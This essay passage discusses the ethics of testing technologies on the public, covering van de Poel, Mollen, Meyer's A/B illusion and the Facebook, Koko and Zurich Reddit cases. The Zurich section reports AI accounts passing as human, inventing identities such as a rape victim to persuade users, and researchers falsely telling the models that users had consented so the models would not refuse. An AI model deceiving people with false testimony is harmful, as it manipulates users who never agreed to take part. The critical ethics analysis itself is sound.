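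Miller also suggested that OpenAI might have broken federal rules if it had ever received federal research money. This is doubtful, because an old grant for a different project would not by itself bring a chatbot's release under the Common Rule. But his moral complaint doesn't depend on the grant. A company with 100 million users doesn't need the approval that a professor with ten subjects does, yet we can't tell from the source of the money what happens to the people involved.

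### New technology as a social experiment

Some philosophers and sociologists think that introducing a new technology is an experiment even if nobody sets out to study it. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, and proposed informed consent as the test of whether such experiments are acceptable. The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer later wrote about "real-world experiments", with society as the laboratory. Their main concern was risks that nobody can predict before a technology is in use. According to van de Poel, a European expert group warned in 2007 that society was in "an unavoidably experimental state", which public debate usually ignored.

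Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if there is too little operational experience with it to be a sufficient guide to its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera and display, was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a good deal about running reactors but have hardly any experience with storing waste for up to 10,000 years. Cleveland State University's *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, an open textbook, treats being experimental as a matter of degree and considers even a new bridge slightly experimental.

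On this view, simply releasing a new kind of AI system is an experiment, while an A/B test of two button colours on an old website is not. The legal definition may reverse both classifications. AI systems, too, can be experimental in only some respects. People have used chatbots for several years and know fairly well how they handle everyday questions, but nobody knows how someone who learnt to write with a chatbot at six will write at forty.

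Van de Poel has a practical reason for using the word "experiment". He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma: while a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do to society, and by the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. Better prediction helps only up to a point, because surprises remain and dramatic but unlikely dangers may distract forecasters. So van de Poel recommends introducing a technology gradually, monitoring its effects and using what people learn to improve it. He argues that society will be experimenting anyway and should do so deliberately, under sixteen ethical conditions that he lists.

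The Cleveland State University textbook argues that since we insist on strict ethical controls for medical experiments, we should also insist on them for experimental technologies, which can affect people at least as much. This argument works only if medical experiments are controlled because of what they share with experimental technologies, and several critics doubt this.

### Does the label add anything?

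The philosopher Martin Peterson has debated van de Poel on this point for years. His textbook chapter, summarised in Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, describes the proposal as asking whether a technology is an ethically acceptable social experiment, rather than whether it is ethically acceptable. The new question might be easier to answer. According to the summary, nobody has formally tested the approach in an institution.

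In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel takes up Peterson's objection that treating new technologies as social experiments merely replaces one question with another. To judge whether an experiment is acceptable, we still have to decide which harms are tolerable and who may impose them. Peterson later criticised three possible motivations for the idea in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017).

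The new question has one advantage, which follows from van de Poel's starting point. In 2022 nobody could have said with confidence whether chatbots would be good for schools, but people could ask whether a company had started small, was watching for harm and could withdraw its product. The answers could differ for two companies that released identical systems. We could demand all of these precautions without calling a deployment an experiment, so the label alone can't justify them. At most it reminds people of precautions they already accept in medicine.

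Mollen lists Sven Ove Hansson among the critics who think the concept of an experiment has become too broad to be useful for analysis. If every new product is an experiment, we can no longer use the word to distinguish a company that withholds a feature from half its users to measure the effect from one that just starts selling something. Hansson separates experiments in the usual scientific sense from observation without an experiment. He also distinguishes experiments meant to find out how the world works from "action-guiding" ones, which test whether an action achieves a desired result. A typical A/B test is action-guiding, so it is a genuine experiment even when its local purpose keeps it outside the Common Rule.

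The most detailed objection comes from Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*. In a traditional experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system, sets the conditions and decides when to stop. Nobody stands outside an electricity network in this way. It depends on laws, billing and insurance as well as cables, and its operators may go on strike or refuse to follow a protocol they find immoral. People inside the network also keep redesigning parts of it. If the technology changes during the supposed experiment, it becomes unclear what anyone has learned and about what. Kroes concludes that we should be cautious about transferring principles such as informed consent from science to the introduction of technology.

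This objection is weaker for some AI deployments than for an electricity network. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can assign versions to users at random, change them overnight and withdraw them. It has much less control over whether schools rewrite their exams or employers cut staff in response, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. An A/B test may therefore be an experiment in Kroes's strict sense even though the spread of chatbots through society is not.

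A lack of control is also a poor reason to relax protection. Kroes himself mentions the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster, in which the people running the experiment lost the ability to stop it. If a release is harder to control than a laboratory study, the people affected may need more protection, though perhaps not in the form of individual consent.

### Mollen's category of real-world research

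Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, uses a narrower category than van de Poel. Mollen calls an activity "real-world research" when someone explicitly intends to learn about an intervention in an everyday setting over which they have little control. This category is wider than the legal one because the knowledge may be purely local and practical.

One of his examples is a police trial in Stratumseind, a nightlife street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where a system analysed video, sound and social media posts for signs of aggression and alerted officers on their phones. Another comes from the Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo, which announced in 2024 that it would test AI software to spot shoplifters on camera and expand its use nationwide if the tests went well. Neither project has to produce a general theory of violence or theft to count as an experiment.

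Mollen and Michael Klenk argue that such tests share a morally important feature they call "coupling". Before the trial, people could visit Stratumseind without being research subjects, but during it they could avoid being subjects only by staying away. How much coupling matters depends on how objectionable it is to be part of the test and on what people must give up to avoid it. Avoiding one street, for example, is usually easier than moving out of an experimental house.

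The three definitions classify the four activities differently:

| Activity | Research under the Common Rule's definition? | Experimental technology? | Real-world research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert academic study on a platform | Yes | Only if there is little experience with the technology | Yes |
| Company A/B test | Depends on whether the company seeks general knowledge | Only if there is little experience with the technology | Yes |
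| Staged release with monitoring | Depends on the purpose of the monitoring | Yes, for a new kind of system | Yes |
| Plain release | No | Yes, for a new kind of system | No |

Mollen's category gives a clear answer for A/B tests and monitored releases, but it still depends on intention. A company that releases a dangerous system and ignores the consequences is not doing real-world research in Mollen's sense. Anyone who wants to restrain that company would have to rely on van de Poel's view or on an ordinary argument about dangerous products.

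### Taylor's call for a new definition

In practice, few digital products are plain releases. Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, points out in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that software companies now keep their products in "continual beta". They watch people use a product in real time and keep changing it, rather than finishing a version before selling it. Her examples include biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and a programme in which mobile providers offer their African customers to firms that want to test financial technology.

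Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case. Students have used ChatGPT to cheat in exams, and lawyers have filed documents with invented case citations. Regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, but Taylor objects that these individuals are the subjects of an experiment on society. She wants regulators and academic disciplines to update the definition of experimentation to include digital, data-driven testing, and to stop assuming that an experiment affects a single, visible group.

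Her proposal would fit the A/B test well, since the people in it often don't know the test exists. But a new definition would have to separate her example of the mobile money programme, in which firms deliberately test products on people, from her example of cheating in exams, which is a side effect that OpenAI didn't need to study or intend. A definition that covers both will be close to van de Poel's, and will face Hansson's objection that it covers too much.

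### Should only scientists have to follow research ethics?

Even if a company's test is real-world research, it might be reasonable to apply research ethics only to universities and publicly funded projects. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, considers four justifications for doing so.

Mollen sees no reason for a general exemption for companies from the rules that govern academic research. Company research is sometimes less dangerous, but an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, while many academic studies that need approval are harmless. Companies and universities both test things on streets and online platforms, so the setting can't explain the difference in treatment. Their goals also overlap, since universities help develop commercial products and companies sometimes investigate questions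 out of curiosity. A particular goal might still justify an exception in a particular case.

Mollen is less certain about professional roles. Scientists might have special duties because science depends on public trust or because the public pays for it. But companies also need trust and use publicly funded roads, and public bodies often run publicly funded policy trials without following research ethics rules. Mollen also dislikes imposing duties only on professions that already accept them, because the strictest rules would then fall on the most willing. He admits this part of his argument is inconclusive.

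Mollen's other argument is that academics could evade ethics review by working with companies. If a university's ethics board would reject a study, a company could collect the data and hand them to the academics, who might not need approval to use "existing" data. He uses Facebook's study of emotional contagion to show how this can happen, but doesn't accuse the academics involved of planning it. The loophole becomes more serious as companies and universities work together more often.

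Mollen's argument supports holding companies and academics to the same standard better than it supports stricter rules for companies. He quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who noted that if companies don't need consent or oversight for experiments on social media, perhaps academics shouldn't either. Mollen prefers to raise the standard for companies but leaves the full argument to others. He also concedes that there is little evidence that research ethics rules reduce harm. A defender of the current arrangement could add that companies already answer to consumer law and to customers who can leave. That reply is somewhat persuasive for paying customers but much less so for the pedestrian, who isn't a customer.

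### The companies' case for gradual release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in 2023 that "gradual iterative deployment is the best way to address the safety issues" with AI. He also said people should start using AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, to get a feel for what the world will be like as these systems improve. On this view, releasing a system is part of making AI safe, and developers who kept it in the laboratory until it was perfect would learn about its problems too late.

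The philosopher Moti Mizrahi quotes both remarks in The Hill article *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* and finds them empty. He argues that releasing a faulty product repeatedly does not repair it, and that Altman didn't say how the company would fix the problems it found. Nobody, he suggests, would accept a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems and announcing that gradual deployment is the best way to deal with them. He wants AI companies to test their products on informed volunteers under controlled conditions first, and to bear the burden of proving that the products are safe.

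The companies have a stronger case than Altman's remarks suggest. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, explains why laboratory tests of large language models leave so much unknown. Benchmarks (standardised tests) can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. A good score may not predict how a model performs in a busy school or office, and a test of "fairness" may not measure fairness. Researchers can't measure some effects, such as lost jobs, by examining the model. Experts can't reliably forecast what the tests miss, because the models are opaque and a larger version may behave in ways that a smaller one did not.

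Some of this knowledge comes from real use. Britain's Department for Education, for example, tried ChatGPT to see whether it could help officials summarise and compare training plans. Such trials show how a system performs in a particular job and what rules an institution needs to use it responsibly. They also let people notice social effects as they emerge. Mollen worries, however, that much of this learning is becoming private, so the public may bear the risk while a company keeps the knowledge to itself.

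Doctors also learn about rare and long-term effects of a drug after it goes on sale, but by then it has gone through several rounds of trials with consenting volunteers. An AI company could follow the same order by first giving a new system to people who know it is a test and agree to use it in their daily lives. This would meet much of the need for realistic conditions, though it would miss effects that appear only when millions of people use a system, and it would not protect people whom the volunteers affect. The need to learn from real use is therefore a good reason to test outside the laboratory, but a weaker reason to start with people who haven't agreed to take part.

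## Three experiments run on users who were not asked

Facebook, the mental health service Koko and a team at the University of Zurich each changed what people read online to learn from the result. All three projects fit Mollen's category of real-world research, and the arguments that followed were mostly about consent. Facebook and Koko's founder said their users had in effect agreed. The Zurich team said that telling people about the study would have made it impossible.

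### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook's News Feed shows users a selection of their friends' posts, chosen by a ranking program. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the selection for 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through text alone. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his two co-authors were at Cornell University when the experiment ran.

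Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. One group of users saw fewer positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed each time it loaded. The post stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote it and could appear in the feed later. Comparison groups lost a matching number of posts at random. Since 46.8% of all posts contained a positive word, a user losing 10% of positive posts was compared with one losing 4.68% of all posts.

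The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own updates. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less.

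Kramer and colleagues argue that even the smallest effect matters on a network of Facebook's size, where it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They treat the change in users' words as a sign that their moods changed. They say imitation can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer positive posts also used more negative words. But the researchers didn't ask users how they felt, so the study is better evidence about what people wrote than about their moods.

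The paper said that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that all users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they opened an account. The policy in force that January did not mention research. According to *Consumer Cases*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Facebook replied that users had consented whether or not the policy used the word "research" (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*). Even the new wording said only that the company might use people's information for research, not that it might change their feeds to see how they reacted.

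The legal scholar James Grimmelmann collected conflicting accounts of Cornell's ethics review in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), had ethical concerns about the study. She said the authors had told her that their university's board approved it on the grounds that Facebook filters feeds all the time, and that the board regarded the data as a "pre-existing dataset". Fiske had chaired a review board for ten years and decided that the journal should not second-guess this one. Cornell, however, said its board had concluded that no review was required, because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

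According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study. If they were right, everyone may have followed the rules. Cornell did not review the study because the company had collected the data, the company did not need a board's approval, and the editor relied on a review that, by Cornell's account, never took place. Mollen worries about this loophole.

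In July 2014 Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection for the paper may have involved practices "not fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He also acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. PNAS did not withdraw the paper.

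Kramer's team had wanted to examine a common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out. He defended the design, saying that its impact on users was the minimum needed to detect an effect and that nobody's posts had been hidden (Marketing Mag, *Head researcher apologises for controversial Facebook experiment*). But he apologised for the way the paper described the research, and conceded that its benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety" (quoted in Lorenzetti, 2014, *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions*). *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails, and that the backlash surprised Facebook, the journal and the researchers. That October, Facebook announced changes to its research practices (Meyer, 2014, *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*).

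Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) draws the opposite lesson, suggesting that the case shows how heavily universities over-regulate social research. That is a fair point about a one-week change with a barely detectable average effect, but Facebook's users would have been no better informed if universities had lighter rules.

### Koko's AI-drafted support messages

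Koko is a nonprofit that connects people who want emotional support with volunteers, through platforms such as Discord. In October 2022 it let volunteers use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to draft replies, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced the results in January 2023 in a Twitter thread that began "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". The experiment covered about 30,000 messages. Messages written with AI got significantly higher ratings than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

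Koko withdrew the feature anyway. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote, quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*. He added that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty". Many readers took "people" to mean those who had asked for help and found out later who had written the answer. Edwards's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* relayed a report that Koko had not informed its 4,000 users first.

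Morris then gave a different account, telling Gizmodo that users had known all along. He said Koko had explained the feature when they joined, and that each message drafted with AI carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". According to Lethbridge (2023), in *Stephen*, he now said the people who "learned" were himself and his team. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports his view that users had consented, and that accepting the standard user agreement would have been enough anyway. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, adds that he believed the experiment was exempt from informed consent requirements.

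The two versions can't both be true of the same users. If the messages carried a label from the start, the people who rated them highly had been told about the AI, and the remark that simulated empathy feels empty was a judgement by Koko's staff. If the label was missing or easy to overlook, the ratings came from people who thought a volunteer had written to them.

The volunteers knew about GPT-3, since they chose whether to send its drafts, but how much the recipients knew is in doubt. Even on Morris's later account, a label told recipients how a message had been written, but not that Koko was comparing their ratings, what might go wrong, or whether they could ask for a reply from a human alone. Critics also objected that Koko had apparently not submitted the experiment for independent review. The bioethicist Art Caplan said that anyone who wanted to set back the use of AI in mental health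 should "start exactly this way".

### The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich answered such posts with AI-written comments from accounts that passed as human, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers have remained anonymous.

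Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the system assigned to posts at random. A "generic" reply drew only on the post itself. For a "personalised" reply, a language model read up to 100 of the user's past posts and comments, then guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A "community aligned" reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post the system generated sixteen candidates, and another model chose one by knockout tournament. The reply usually appeared after about fifteen minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content.

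Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for replies by human users. The claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people is based on these rates. Personalising replies by guessing details about the post's author made almost no difference.

The claim needs some caution because the rates come from only 478 posts. The team had answered 1,061 but discarded more than half of them after they were deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. That is still well above the human figure but below all three rates in the draft. Comments on deleted posts may explain part of the gap. A delta is also a public gesture in a debate, and the draft reports no follow-up on whether anyone kept the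 new opinion.

The AI also had an advantage over honest users because it could invent personal experiences to suit its argument. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts in *META* that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment described in the first person how a 22-year-old woman had targeted the writer when he was 15. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. The draft does not separate the effect of better arguments from that of false testimony.

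iAfrica reports that the researchers also told the models, falsely, in their instructions that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They probably did this to stop the models from refusing the task.

### What the Zurich committee decided, and what followed

The university's ethics committee had seen the project beforehand. In a news report archived in the public AI Incident Database, a university spokeswoman said the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. But the researchers remained responsible for the project, and the committee's assessments were only recommendations, whereas an American review board can reject a study.

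This advice is hard to reconcile with the approval the researchers cited. The forum banned undisclosed AI, so a team that followed its rules could not have run this experiment. The researchers also changed the design without consulting the committee first. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones. The committee therefore could not assess beforehand the part of the study that profiled people from their posting history.

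The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was so important that the study had to go ahead. They also said that they had checked every comment and that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views. A further defence, quoted in another AI Incident Database report, was that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. This doesn't address the deception, which was the moderators' main objection.

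The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university replied that the committee had no legal power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights and the risks, including trauma, were "minimal". It also formally warned the principal investigator. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says that taking part in a study is a service to others, so people must learn of the risks even if they are low.

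On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and later improved its tools for detecting similar ones. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university said the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish. The university's committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

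With Reddit's permission, the moderators released a public archive of the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed used for their 2026 analysis. Other researchers have learned something from the experiment, even though the team that ran it withdrew its paper.

### Was secrecy scientifically necessary?

The Zurich team told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The scientific reason, given in their draft, was that earlier experiments often used paid volunteers who knew researchers were observing them, and such people may not behave as they would in an ordinary argument.

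Disclosure appears to affect the result. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Labeling the Zurich comments as AI-written might therefore have made them more persuasive, although a forum that bans AI could easily have reacted with hostility instead.

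But researchers can hide whether a participant is talking to a human or an AI without hiding the study itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), every participant gave informed consent and then talked to one or the other without being told which. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants also consented, and a debriefing revealed whether the persuader had been human or AI and corrected any wrong answers where the right one was already known.

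Requiring consent has not stopped researchers from studying sensitive subjects either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three studies of political persuasion in which all participants consented, with approval from Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI argue for false theories. They warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, didn't hide the use of AI, and corrected the false claims before anyone exposed to them left.

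The closest comparison is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Yale and Columbia had classed the study as exempt, but the researchers still asked for consent. The 3,160 participants agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, and an AI then tried to influence them covertly for eight weeks. Their political views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation. The researchers set up instant alerts so they could respond to unsafe exchanges.

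This result doesn't refute the Zurich figures, since changes in measured opinion are not the same as deltas in a public forum. It does show that people can agree to hidden persuasion in general without knowing when it will happen. The Zurich team's objection still partly holds, because volunteers may stay on their guard even after several weeks. The draft also reports that no user ever raised the suspicion that bots were involved. A study of volunteers could not show whether bots would go unnoticed in a community that did not expect them, and researchers probably do need some secrecy to find out.

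The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested a model's persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum instead. This method doesn't deceive users, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. The Zurich design was better for answering that question. The moderators also said that they would have refused permission, and the rules gave the researchers good reason to expect this. O'Neil's doubt about skipping consent because people are likely to refuse therefore applies here, whatever the scientific value of secrecy.

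Facebook could have recruited volunteers for a study in which their feeds might change at some point. The study would have taken longer, because detecting such small effects requires many volunteers, and it might have been less representative, because people who volunteer may differ from other users.

### What was missing, and who was harmed

| Element | Facebook | Koko | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
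| Disclosure beforehand | Only a general data policy | Disputed | None |
| Check that people understood | None | None reported | None |
| Freedom to refuse or leave the study | No opt-out | Unclear | None, and the forum already banned undisclosed AI |
| Outside review beforehand | Cornell's board saw no need | Apparently none | Yes, but the team did not follow all the advice |
| Information afterwards | A journal article more than two years later | A Twitter thread | A notice to the moderators, who told users |

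None of the three organisations is known to have checked whether people had the capacity to consent. This matters most at Koko, where users arrive in distress.

Nobody has shown that any of these experiments injured a particular person, but the organisers didn't gather the evidence needed to find out. Facebook's average effect was tiny, but an average over hundreds of thousands of people can hide a few who were badly affected, and the published analysis included no check for users who were already depressed. Koko's ratings show that people liked the messages, which is some evidence against immediate harm, but they don't show how anyone was a week later.

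Critics of the Zurich experiment say the harm is visible. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler pointed to the users' reactions. The researchers had always planned to tell the community, so they could have foreseen this distress, even if people became upset only because they found out. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum itself, which depends on members believing that they are arguing with people. Some of the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement raised the question of trust. These comments are evidence of concern, but only a lasting fall in participation would show that the forum had lost its members' trust.

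## Whether testing on some people is worse than releasing to everyone

Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who sided with Cornell over the Facebook study, thinks much of the anger at such experiments is misguided. People object when a company tries two policies on randomly chosen groups, she argues, but accept the company imposing either policy on everybody without testing it. She calls this mistake the "A/B illusion". The untested policy can expose more people to harm, and the company learns less from it. If she is right, critics who object to AI companies' A/B tests but not to their untested releases should be more concerned about the releases.

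### Two letters to staff

Meyer's *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* explains an example that she and Christopher Chabris used in a newspaper article. A company adds money to whatever its employees save for retirement, but the chief executive worries that some save too little to benefit fully. The company already sends everyone a letter about the scheme, and the chief executive has a hunch that low savers would save more if the letter also told them what colleagues their own age were saving.

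She could change everyone's letter next year and see whether savings rise. But a rise might be due to a pay increase, and if savings fell, they might have fallen further with the old letter. To measure the new letter's effect, she would have to send it to a random half of the staff and the old one to the rest in the same year. She couldn't announce the comparison beforehand, because employees who knew about it might behave differently.

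Meyer points out that the chief executive could send everyone either the old letter or the new one, and nobody would think she needed their consent. In the test, each employee gets one of the same two letters, so Meyer sees no cause for outrage. The test is also less risky for each employee than sending everyone the worse letter. If one letter had a 2% chance of leaving an employee worse off and the other a 4% chance, an employee whose letter depended on a coin toss would face a 3% chance. And if the new letter discourages saving, the test affects half the staff for one year, while an untested letter might go to everyone for years before anybody noticed the damage.

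*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes how Pearson Education gave students at different schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with different encouraging messages and one with none. Critics condemned the experiment, although Meyer and colleagues knew of no complaints about the earlier software, which also had no such messages. The students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that added messages on instinct, without testing them, might have given everyone a worse product.

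Meyer defends only low-risk A/B tests of how a policy affects the people who live with it, and only when asking for consent would spoil the result rather than just be inconvenient. She also supports outside review beforehand and debriefing afterwards, in which researchers tell people what they did and why. She thinks the Facebook researchers should have arranged both.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo objected that A/B tests aren't all harmless just because some are, and that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers. Meyer replied that she had never proposed letting companies decide alone what counts as low risk. That condition matters for AI companies because they usually make this decision themselves.

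### Do people object to the experiment or to the policy?

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the illusion exists in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each person read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants to prevent catheter infections by reminding doctors of the safety rules. On average, people rated printing the rules on doctors' badges 3.93 and hanging posters 4.35, but they rated an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other only 2.74.

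Six of seven further scenarios showed the same pattern. In one about retirement plans, which was much like the letters, 19% of people objected to each policy and 37% objected to testing them against each other. Clinicians disliked the hospital experiments about as much as the general public did.

None of the descriptions of policies or tests mentioned consent. Yet in the four experiments whose written comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. And 24% complained that the test treated people like "guinea pigs" or experimented on them improperly, while only one of the 791 people who read about a policy said anything similar. These comments are good evidence that many people demand consent for experiments but don't think about it when they consider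 policies.

The ratings are harder to interpret, and Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) use an example in *Experimentation Aversion* to explain why. Suppose 30% of people can't digest dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert would upset the first group, and serving everyone a peanut dessert would upset the second. Choosing between the two desserts at random would upset both groups, or 60% of people, even though nobody minds randomising.

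Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy each person likes least. Meyer and colleagues' participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst's team surveyed 99 new people to estimate how strongly one person's ratings of two policies correlate, and used that estimate to pair up the old ratings. Across seven scenarios, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, which showed no sign of an aversion to experiments.

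The same three researchers had reached this conclusion in *Critical Condition*, based on six studies of their own. When participants accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018) planned a related study in which Amazon's recommendation system would suggest either the most highly rated products or the most profitable ones. Anyone who disliked that test might simply dislike being steered towards Amazon's most profitable products.

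To settle the dispute, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test, so that each person's rating of the test could be compared with their own ratings of the policies (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*).

| Scenario | Average of the two policies | Each person's least-liked policy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 |
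| Blood pressure drugs | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| Retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| Self-driving cars | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 |

In every scenario but the last, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked least. Dietvorst and colleagues also objected that in the hospital scenario, the director knows two ways to prevent deadly infections and, only in the experiment, visibly withholds one from each patient. Withholding a lifesaving measure can't explain the result for retirement plans, where nobody's life is at stake.

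Some people object to experiments as such, but they are a minority. About 24% of the participants in Heck and colleagues' study objected to the test but to neither policy. When the participants ranked the three options, 44% put the test last and 37% put it first.

### Later replications

*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) questioned the finding again. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) points out that the first paper's exact repetition of an earlier study had reproduced the aversion. The aversion disappeared only in six looser versions, and only on some measures. Those versions changed many things at once. For example, participants judged several hospitals on six questions each, instead of one doctor on one question. Nobody can tell which change mattered, so the looser versions are weak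 evidence against the effect, though they do suggest that it depends on how researchers ask.

Whether people object to an experiment also depends on what it tests. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. But 65% of the public ranked a trial of two COVID-19 vaccines as the best option. Vogt and colleagues suggest that people accept an experiment more readily when they can see that no expert knows the answer yet. They also mention separate work in which telling people that subjects would give consent reduced the objections but did not remove them.

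People are more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the morally best option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The programme could send a letter stressing what people would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside the refrigerator, or test one against the other. While 39% of people called the test the morally best option, 61% said they would choose it if the decision were theirs. When the decision could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% of the public and 67% of 75 policy experts chose the test.

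This suggests that moral ratings exaggerate the opposition to experiments. But the participants were choosing for other people and could earn money by predicting the results, so their willingness to randomise a stranger's refrigerator reminder doesn't mean they would consent to being randomised themselves.

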